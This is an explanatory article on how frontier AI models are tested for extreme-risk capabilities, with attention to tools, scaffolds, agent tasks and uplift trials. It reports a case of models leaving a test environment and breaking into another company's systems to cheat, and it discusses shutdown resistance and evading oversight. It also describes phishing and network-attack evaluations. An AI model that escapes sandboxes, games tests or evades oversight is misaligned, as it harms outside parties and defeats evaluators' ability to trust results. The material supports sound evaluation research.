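# Tests for extreme risks from AI, and how they handle tool use and abrupt gains in capability

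## Models, tools and the reasons for testing

Companies that build advanced AI models, along with some governments and independent groups, test the models for abilities that could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These abilities include breaking into computer systems and giving useful help with biological weapons. Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the approach in 2023, when most people used AI models as chatbots that answered one question at a time. Since then, developers have connected models to web browsers, command lines and other software, and a model's abilities may depend on which of these it can use. A test therefore measures a model together with the tools the testers gave it, and the result can become outdated when someone adds another tool.

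### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The number of tokens a model reads and writes is the usual measure of how much work it has done.

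A model learns to produce its next token from examples, rather than following rules that someone wrote out. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with more than 100 contributors, describes how developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

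Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adapts the model to a particular kind of work. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning can cost far less than the initial training. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model. People other than the original developer can also fine-tune a model if they have a copy of its weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

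Using a model does not change its weights. When someone types in a question, the model can draw only on what training stored in those weights and on the text in front of it. Developers now train many models to add to that text by writing out intermediate steps before answering, which uses extra tokens and improves results, especially in mathematics and programming. Two people can get quite different work from the same model because they give it different text.

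### One bug, three set-ups

Suppose a library charges 20 cents for each day a book is late. Its billing program has a bug, and readers complain of being charged 20 cents for books they returned on the due date.

The librarian could paste the lines that count late days into a chat window, add the complaint and ask what is wrong. Without using tools, the model generates an answer saying that the code counts the due date as a late day, along with a corrected version. The answer is probably right, since training data contain many mistakes of this kind. But nobody has run the new code, so if it contains another mistake, the librarian will find out when another reader complains.

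The same model can test its correction if it has a code interpreter, a program that runs code and returns the output. The model writes the correction as before, then adds a few lines that try it on books returned zero, one and ten days late, and a request to run the code. Software around the model detects the request, passes the code to the interpreter and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. If the output is 0, 1 and 10, the correction works on those cases. If it is 1, 2 and 11, the model can revise its answer before the librarian sees it.

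The interpreter is a tool, meaning anything outside the model that the model can call on. Web browsers and computer-controlled laboratory equipment are also tools. The model still only produces text, which other software turns into action.

The interpreter ran only the lines the librarian had pasted, but the library's program has other parts. So the librarian gives the model a copy of every file and tells it to fix the fault, with no further help. The model asks for a list of the files, opens the ones that mention due dates, changes the day count and runs the tests that came with the program. One test fails because the part of the program that sends reminder letters uses the same day count, and the change would make the letters go out a day late. With the error message now in its text, the model restores the old day count, corrects the fine calculation instead and runs the tests again. When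 they all pass, it stops.

An agent did the work here. An agent is a model with tools and a scaffold, and it works through a task over many steps. The scaffold is the program around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and lets it act repeatedly. Usage varies a little, and Bengio and colleagues count the tools as part of the scaffolding. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, adds to its definition that an agent acts "with little to no human oversight", as this one did once the librarian had given the instruction.

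Real bug-fixing agents follow the same loop. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes one, RepairAgent, in which the model chooses an action, reads the output and continues until the tests pass or progress stalls. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined records of 7,745 attempts by agents to fix bugs from public software projects. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, and the figure ranged from 2 to 19 depending on the model and the scaffold.

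Each pass through the loop uses tokens, and the total grows faster than the number of steps. The model retains nothing between steps, so the scaffold typically resends the instructions, files and earlier results each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes everything so far, ten steps require 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 input tokens. Twenty steps require 210,000. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of traffic on a service that passes users' requests to models from dozens of companies, input made up 99% of the tokens that agents used in October 2026.

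A token budget limits the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by capping the number of tokens it may use. An agent that reaches its budget stops, whether or not it has finished the task.

Giving an AI agent more tools does not always improve its work. Lin and colleagues tested three agents on 200 bugs, varying their permission to run code, for 3,000 attempts in all. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fixed 64% of the bugs when it could run code freely. When it could not, it fixed 63% and used 56% fewer tokens. Across the two commercial agents, the gap in bugs fixed was 1.25 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

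The attempts suggest why. The commercial agents made only one edit in more than half of their cases, whether or not they also ran code. When an attempt failed, the agent's own tests had usually passed, and the mistake showed up only in the official tests.

This warning is useful but narrow. The agents that could not run the project's code could still search, read and edit the files over many steps, so the experiment removed only one tool. It also used a kind of task that can often be done by reading the code carefully.

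### Who tests, and what depends on the results

A model gets its abilities from training rather than from a specification, so its developer has to test it to learn what it can do. Some of those abilities are unwelcome. For example, a model that can find a bug in a library's software may also find one that lets an intruder into a hospital's computers. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to act while it still controls who can use the model. The developer permanently loses that control if it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

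These tests inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That reasoning depends heavily on how thorough the tests were. Many developers now have safety policies that specify in advance which results call for which protections. Both regulations and company commitments require such assessments, and Bengio and colleagues point out in the Singapore Consensus that the outcome determines whether systems costing billions of dollars can go into use.

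Developers test their own models, and outside groups run further tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the outside groups it had worked with as the American and British government institutes and three independent organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside groups tested GPT-5 in areas including deception, hacking, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods.

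The British body is the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had still not published the framework the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge what the tests involve.

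It also matters when outside testers get access to a model. OpenAI says it began giving them early versions with GPT-4, in 2023. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside testers often worked on the final version, shortly before its public release. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo Research has an interest here, since it wants to be one of the evaluators given the same access as employees, but that doesn't undermine its point about internal use.

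Testing practice has begun to change. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and did not tie it to model releases. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

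### One test, many later uses

Earlier access helps with timing, but whoever runs a test, it covers only one version of a model, with one set of tools, one scaffold and one token budget, over a limited period. After release, a great many people use the model for months or years. Some connect it to tools that did not exist during testing. Others write a better scaffold, allow ten times as many tokens or fine-tune the model on their own examples. Of these changes, only fine-tuning alters the weights, and none requires repeating the expensive pre-training.

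Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. This has made testing harder. The Singapore Consensus says results "may depend substantially on the system configuration and evaluation setup". Bengio and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the system's version, its environment, the criteria for success and their elicitation methods, meaning how they tried to bring out the model's best performance. Readers can then see what the testers measured, but learning how the model would perform with a different scaffold or a larger budget still requires another test or a forecast.

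OpenRouter's traffic shows how far everyday use has moved from the chat window. Agents accounted for 79% of the tokens on the service in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. In October, agents' conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with 6 for people typing, and agents used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for people. The average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average human request.

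OpenRouter is one service among many, and it sorts accounts by how they behave, so some of its "agents" may have a person watching every step. Agents now account for most of what models read and write on the service, but they made only 21% of the requests in November.

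## What tests for dangerous capabilities measure

The best-known plan for testing models for the risk of very large harms predates nearly all of this agent traffic. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test each new model, and the weaker models that precede it, for a set of dangerous abilities, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead with training and release. The 21 authors included staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the plan would restrain, as well as people at universities and research groups.

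### What makes a risk extreme

Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely people use the model. They suggest judging this by the number of deaths or the cost of economic or environmental damage, or by disruption to the social and political order, such as a war between states, a serious decline in public debate, or governments and the public losing power over their own affairs. They give no numbers for the political harms, which are also harder to test for. A tester can check whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but it isn't obvious what test result would indicate a risk of decline in public debate.

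The plan covers harm from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, and from misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It leaves out harm from models that do an important job badly, since ordinary accuracy tests already deal with that. It also leaves out harms that depend mostly on how AI interacts with the economy and society, because testing a model reveals little about them.

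### Capability and propensity

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, not whether it is inclined to. Shevlane and colleagues call a test of that inclination, or propensity, an "alignment evaluation." A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email has that capability even if it refuses every request to write one.

Dangerous capability and misalignment can occur separately. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which makes it dangerous but not misaligned. A model can also break its rules but be too weak to do much harm. The two occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, without being told to, got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information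 that helped them cheat on the test.

Alignment evaluations should check whether a model pursues long-term goals of its own, seeks power, resists shutdown or joins other AI systems in working against people. They should also check whether it resists malicious users' attempts to misuse it. Shevlane and colleagues expect alignment to be harder to evaluate than capabilities. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a model that behaves well in a hundred settings may still behave badly in another. For example, it might write that it doesn't object to shutdown, then try to prevent shutdown when it has a real chance.

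### Nine capabilities and a rule

Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities and say that the list is incomplete.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Make people believe false statements, keep track of what to withhold and pass as human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
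| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of existing weapons or help to build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones so that they do better at dangerous tasks |
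| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart, and behave differently in each |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power and run many other AI systems |

Most of these would help someone attack or gain influence. Situational awareness is there because it would help a misaligned model avoid human oversight.

A simple rule for developers is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Developers don't first have to estimate how likely misuse is. To release such a model, they would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended.

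The rule is practical because it starts from what testers can measure best. But the word "sufficient" is hard to apply, because few harms on this scale need only a model, and a well-equipped laboratory might need help with just one step. CSIS therefore wants testers to name the person or group who would use the model and ask which missing resource it would supply. The answer for the same model would differ between a novice, a trained expert and a state weapons programme.

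### From training to release

Under the plan, before training a large model, the developer tests earlier models and small experimental ones to try to forecast what the large one will be able to do. It tests again at regular intervals during training, and should delay or pause the run if a result is worrying. The developer can then investigate where the ability came from, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues advise companies to plan for delays and avoid firm promises to customers about release dates.

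Before release, the developer writes a risk assessment that covers whether to release the model and with what protections. Outside researchers and auditors also test the model, and industry standards or regulation could guarantee them a minimum amount of time to do so. The developer releases the model in stages, adding users as evidence of safety builds up. It then monitors how people use the model, writes new tests for anything unexpected, and can restrict or withdraw the model at any time.

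A model might also need testing before the company's own employees use it, because one that helps engineers write code could insert subtle flaws. Three years later, Apollo Research was still complaining that companies used models internally long before outsiders had tested them.

Developers would also report results to regulators, other developers and researchers. Publishing results is risky because attackers can learn what is possible and competitors can learn that they are falling behind. One suggestion is for developers to tell each other only that a model has passed some high threshold, and to withhold the details until release.

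### Knowledge questions

Evaluators first need a way to score a model on a dangerous capability such as "weapons acquisition". The easiest way is to give it an exam.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, especially working out why an experiment failed. It leaves out openly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The version in use in April 2026 had 322 questions, some with images. In the recommended format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model scores only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Ten statements allow 1,024 selections, so guessing hardly helps.

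Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a model anyone can download, got 52% on the 107 text-only questions in a later version of the test, without tools and with a single reply to each. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. SecureBio measured a score of 52.0% for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on the full test with images, so the two scores don't show that the models are equally good. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test.

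These results are striking, but the comparison with experts needs care. Virologists who score 21% presumably still run successful experiments, so the test must measure something other than the ability to do that work. Wide knowledge, which models have plenty of, raises scores, and the test involves no handling of cells or equipment. Reflection AI itself warns that the test doesn't measure laboratory work or how much a model would help a user.

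Scoring higher than experts also no longer distinguishes one model from another. On a similar exam about dangerous human pathogens, the reference score for experts is 31%, and all 13 models that Reflection AI compared scored between 48% and 61%.

Exam scores can also mix capability with propensity, because the simplest scoring method counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the pathogen exam when SecureBio ran it, so its raw score would be a poor measure of its knowledge. SecureBio therefore also looks at accuracy on the questions a model did answer, though a model that answers only one question in ten may be answering the easier ones.

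### Agent tasks

To find out whether a model can complete a job, which an exam can't show, testers give an agent a goal, some tools and a computer to work on, and check what it achieves.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is an early example from the group now called METR. It examined how close models were to surviving on their own by earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves and adapting to setbacks. The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. All four could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and delegate parts of a task to further agents.

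The researchers chose tasks that should be easier than surviving independently, so an agent that fails most of them probably can't survive on its own. The easiest task was to find a password on a computer, which all four agents did. One of the hardest was a phishing attack, in which the agent had to trick a particular student (who had agreed to take part) into giving away a university password.

The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 attempts. On eight of the 12 tasks, all four agents failed. In one phishing attempt, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target, drafted an invitation to a university event, built an unconvincing fake login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site.

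Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from surviving on their own. They cautioned that the results described four particular agents and set no upper limit on what somebody could build from the same models. Better scaffolds, custom tools or fine-tuning might produce a more dangerous agent.

They also had to deal with refusals. Since they were testing ability rather than inclination, an overseer rewrote each refusal as an offer to draw up a plan and let the model continue. The phishing attempt needed ten such changes, about 6% of the agent's actions. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a biology task and then submitted a partly correct solution. A tester who scored every refusal as zero would have missed these partial solutions.

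Scoring a long task only by its final outcome discards information about how far a model got. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so scoring only the outcome would have rated it the same as a model that completed no steps.

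*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps of the same simulated attack into nine milestones and scores progress by those. Partial scores give earlier warning than a pass or fail does. But the steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker who stops at step 22 of 32 hasn't got the data at the end, so completing 22 steps doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to being dangerous.

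A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders working on it, and the agent wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI couldn't tell from its tests whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Even so, finishing the attack was a large advance over the clumsy phishing attempt of 2023.

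How attempts are counted can change a test result considerably. Reflection AI gave Beam a computer-based DNA design task with ten target sequences and ran each three times. A program checked whether each design met four requirements. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82%. The company excluded two other attempts in which the model kept calling its tools incorrectly until time ran out. Counting those as failures, which seems fairer for a test of an agent, lowers the figure to 77%. Counting a target as solved if any of its attempts succeeded raises it to 100%. The 100% figure may matter most for safety, because an attacker can try again, provided they can recognise which attempt worked.

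### Trials with people

A model could be dangerous by helping people as well as by acting alone, particularly in biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work. The most direct test of this help is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how they do. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that laboratories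 handle routinely. They got safety training but no protocols or lessons on the equipment, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2% of that group), as did five without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap this small.

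The models made no detectable difference to whether people finished the work, but there are signs that they helped along the way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a very large benefit was unlikely.

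The trial was also less able to detect a benefit than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result isn't proof that AI doesn't help.

Models helped people far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't drawing on the models' full ability. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus.

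The most likely explanation is that a correct answer is enough to complete a computer task, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out. Participants in the laboratory trial had to keep cells alive and free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also made mistakes that a novice might not spot, such as recommending the wrong materials for assembling DNA. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so how people used the tools may partly explain why the models didn't help more.

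The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had moved on to newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues say their estimate shouldn't be treated as a worst case, or as an estimate of what would happen if someone added software that automates laboratory work.

Reflection AI ran a faster and much weaker trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and an expert graded the plans. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another downloadable model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person produced about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

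The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros are mildly reassuring, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure what either model added. It compared Beam with a rival because Reflection AI judges a release by whether it adds to the risk from comparable downloadable models. That is reasonable for one company deciding on one release, but as a general standard it would let the total danger keep growing, since each new model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last. The rule in the 2023 plan avoids this problem because it depends on what a model's capabilities would be enough to do, whatever else people can download.

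### Whether a list misses combinations

A fair objection to testing the nine capabilities separately is that real attacks combine them. AISI says its own shorter hacking challenges, even the expert ones, test particular skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. CSIS argues more broadly that danger depends on a model's skills together with the person using it, the steps of the task and the surroundings. If so, a model could get an unalarming score on every test and still be dangerous.

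Shevlane and colleagues anticipated the objection, writing that the riskiest scenarios will combine several dangerous capabilities and calling for research into which combinations are worst. They add that a model needn't have every ability itself, since a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply what it lacks. Their rule also applies to a model's whole set of capabilities, rather than to each score separately.

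This principle is reasonable, but nobody is going to design a test for every combination, since nine capabilities make 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. Long tasks that need several abilities at once, such as the 32-step attack, are more practical, but a single missing skill can hide all the others. The phishing agent of 2023 failed partly because it couldn't get through a sign-up form, which a human accomplice could have filled in within minutes. Testers therefore need to assess individual skills as well as the whole task, and consider which missing skills somebody could easily supply.

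### Tools and sudden gains in the 2023 plan

Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left generally useful abilities off their list of dangerous capabilities. They gave browsing the internet and understanding text as examples, while accepting that such abilities could matter for both misuse and misalignment. The choice is understandable, since a list that included understanding text would flag every language model. But as a result, their plan addresses tool use only in places.

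One mention of tools is in a list of qualities that good tests should have. Developers often build models into larger systems with external tools, other models or output filters, and according to the list, testers should study a model both with and without these additions. Testers should also bring out hidden abilities, and the list includes prompting and fine-tuning as ways to do this, but doesn't mention adding a tool.

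The advice for after release includes testing a model again before expanding its access to external tools, if the expansion could increase risk. A large change could mean repeating the whole process. The security advice includes tightly controlling and monitoring a model's access to tools such as code execution, and being able to cut its connections quickly.

The other passages are in a list of six limitations (introduced in the paper as five). One is that a model might use other models as tools, including ones not yet released, and so gain abilities that no earlier test could have shown. Another is that a model may already have abilities that researchers haven't noticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning could greatly improve its results. A third is emergence, where an ability appears only in larger models, which undermines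 forecasts from smaller ones. The others are unforeseen routes to harm, a shortage of mature outside testing, and the danger that people trust the results too much.

Shevlane and colleagues recognise that tools and sudden gains in capability can make a test result out of date, but they are much less specific about what to do. An appendix lists web browsing, telephone calls, code execution, robotic hardware, connections to other software and lasting memory as things a developer could restrict when it releases a model. They don't specify which of these a test should include. They want tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can see a model approaching a dangerous level, but they don't set how large a safety margin to keep. They also call for retesting at "regular intervals" during training and "on an ongoing basis" after release, without saying how often. A broad plan from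 2023 could hardly have named the tools of 2026, and company safety policies have since had to settle such details.

One gap concerns what should trigger a new test. Shevlane and colleagues offer two measures for deciding whether a change to a released model is large. The first is how much extra training the model has had. Connecting a model to a new tool requires no training, so by this measure even adding a fully automated laboratory would count as no change. The second is how much the model improves on important tests, which the developer can find out only by testing the model with the new tool.

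## What tools add to a model

Measuring change by the amount of extra training, as Shevlane and colleagues suggested, misses the effect of a new tool. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts tools on the same scale by estimating how much more training computation would have improved a model as much as a tool or other addition did. For most of the techniques it covers, matching the improvement would have taken more than five times the original training computation. That is a large effect for additions that are often cheap, but some of the estimates are much better supported than others, and the method doesn't work when a tool lets a model do something entirely new.

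### Models and systems

A test score depends on five things:

*score* = *f*(model, tools, scaffold, token budget, task)

Nobody can write out *f* as a formula, but the notation is a reminder that changing any of the five inputs can change the score. The librarian, for instance, got a better correction from the same model by adding tools and a scaffold. Any published score was obtained with specific choices for all five, even if the publication doesn't list them.

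A system's capability is what one combination of model, tools, scaffold and budget can do, while a model's capability is better understood as the best that any combination built around it could do. Testers can only measure systems, so each score is a lower bound on the model's capability, unless luck or leaked answers inflated it.

To measure what a tool adds, a tester has to add it and keep the other four things the same. This is hard because a tool needs a scaffold that can run it, and reading its output uses tokens. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) suggest that a system without tools keeps 69% of its performance. But the comparison behind that figure also switches from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's GPT-4o, as they acknowledge, so it mixes the effect of the tools with the difference between the models.

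Gringras and Salahshoor mainly studied how researchers report their tests. They identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. They write that without such details, a claim about capability "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Even a model's name can refer to a system. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how such safeguards affected outside tests of the earlier Fable 5, which refused 9% of the questions in one exam. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures or scored the two models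 separately.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) presents a more radical view, that a model with a code interpreter and a web browser is a different cognitive system from the model alone, much as writing and libraries extended human intelligence. If so, tests without tools will gradually lose their meaning, and people will certainly learn less from them about the products they use. But testers still need these tests to measure how much a tool adds to a model's score. A score without tools also gives some idea of how capable a model would remain if its developer cut off its access to them in an emergency.

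### Five kinds of enhancement

A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a model after its main training. Davidson and colleagues sort these techniques into five kinds:

- **Tools:** teaching a model to use something outside itself, such as a web browser.
- **Prompting:** changing the text the model receives, for example by including a solved example.
- **Scaffolding:** writing a program that organises the model's work and passes information between copies of it.
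- **Solution choice:** generating several answers and choosing which to submit.
- **Data:** producing more or better examples for fine-tuning.

These kinds overlap. An agent usually combines tools, prompting and a scaffold, and many scaffolds also generate several answers and choose among them.

The table gives an example of each kind, with its estimated gain and cost. A gain of 13 means the technique helped as much as multiplying the training computation by 13 would have.

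| Kind | Example | Estimated gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser | About 13 on questions needing long answers | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on two sets of maths problems | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Above 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
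| Solution choice | A fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Above 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Above 67 on two hard sets of problems, about 5 on two easier ones | 10% | Unchanged |

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit because scores on different tests aren't comparable. Ten more points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten more on a test of general knowledge. They chose training computation, since models generally improve as developers use more of it. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps to calculate:

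1. Measure the performance, *p*, of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance with the enhancement, *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Both amounts should be the smallest that could produce the performance in question. If a developer trains inefficiently, the ratio reflects that inefficiency as well as the effect of the enhancement.

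The third step is difficult because nobody is going to train a series of very large models just to find *C′*. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for a smaller model that, with the enhancement, had beaten a larger model without it. When they found such a pair, they took the ratio of the larger model's training computation to the smaller model's as a minimum for the gain. When they didn't, they sometimes fitted a line to the scores of models of different sizes and used it to estimate *C′*. The two LATS estimates show how much the choice of method affects the result.

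### LATS

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a scaffold that explores many possible solutions to a problem. For a programming problem, the model first writes its own tests and then five candidate programs, and the scaffold runs each program on those tests. The model reads the results, rates the candidates and writes notes on what went wrong. The scaffold then picks a promising candidate, and the model writes five new versions of it. After up to eight rounds, the scaffold submits the highest-rated program.

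To decide which candidate to develop, the scaffold calculates

*V* + *w*√(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

for each one. *V* is the candidate's average value so far, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *N*ₚ is the number of visits to the candidate it came from. The second term gives a bonus to candidates that the search has neglected, and the weight *w* sets the size of that bonus. Without it, the search might spend every round on an early candidate that only looked good.

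Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-3.5 solved 46.9% when it reasoned step by step without test results, 56.9% with a simpler scaffold that gave it the results, and 83.8% with LATS. The larger GPT-4 solved 80.1% without LATS and 92.7% with it.

By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten times as many as GPT-3.5's, at about 2 × 10²⁴. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat plain GPT-4, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that LATS improved GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

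The margin was only about six problems, and OpenAI hasn't published either model's training computation. But OpenAI may well have improved its training methods for GPT-4 as well as using more computation. If so, ten times the computation alone would have produced a weaker model than GPT-4, and the true gain would be higher than the estimate.

The estimate for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, is much weaker. On 100 of these questions, GPT-3.5 scored 32% with a simple search scaffold and 71% with the best version of LATS, a difference of 39 points. Davidson and colleagues had no score from a larger model that LATS had beaten. Another paper had reported a 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they assumed that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points. Gaining 39 points would then take

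*C′/C* = 10^(39/15) = 10^2.6 ≈ 400

times the computation.

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so these two scores can't show whether the relationship is linear. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain, and in their appendix they recommend testing models of at least three sizes before fitting a line. The estimate is also extremely sensitive to the slope. It would fall from 400 times to about 90 if tenfold computation added 20 points, and rise to about 8,000 if it added 10. A model with 400 times GPT-3.5's computation would also have had 40 times GPT-4's, which is far outside the range of the data.

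The experiment also gave LATS help that a user wouldn't normally have. The agent could make up to 50 attempts, and after each one the test environment indicated whether the answer was right. The best version answered from memory first and searched Wikipedia only if that answer was marked wrong. The simple scaffold scored 38% when it also made repeated attempts and kept the best. Using that score as the baseline lowers the estimated gain from about 400 to about 160.

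### The range of estimates and the costs

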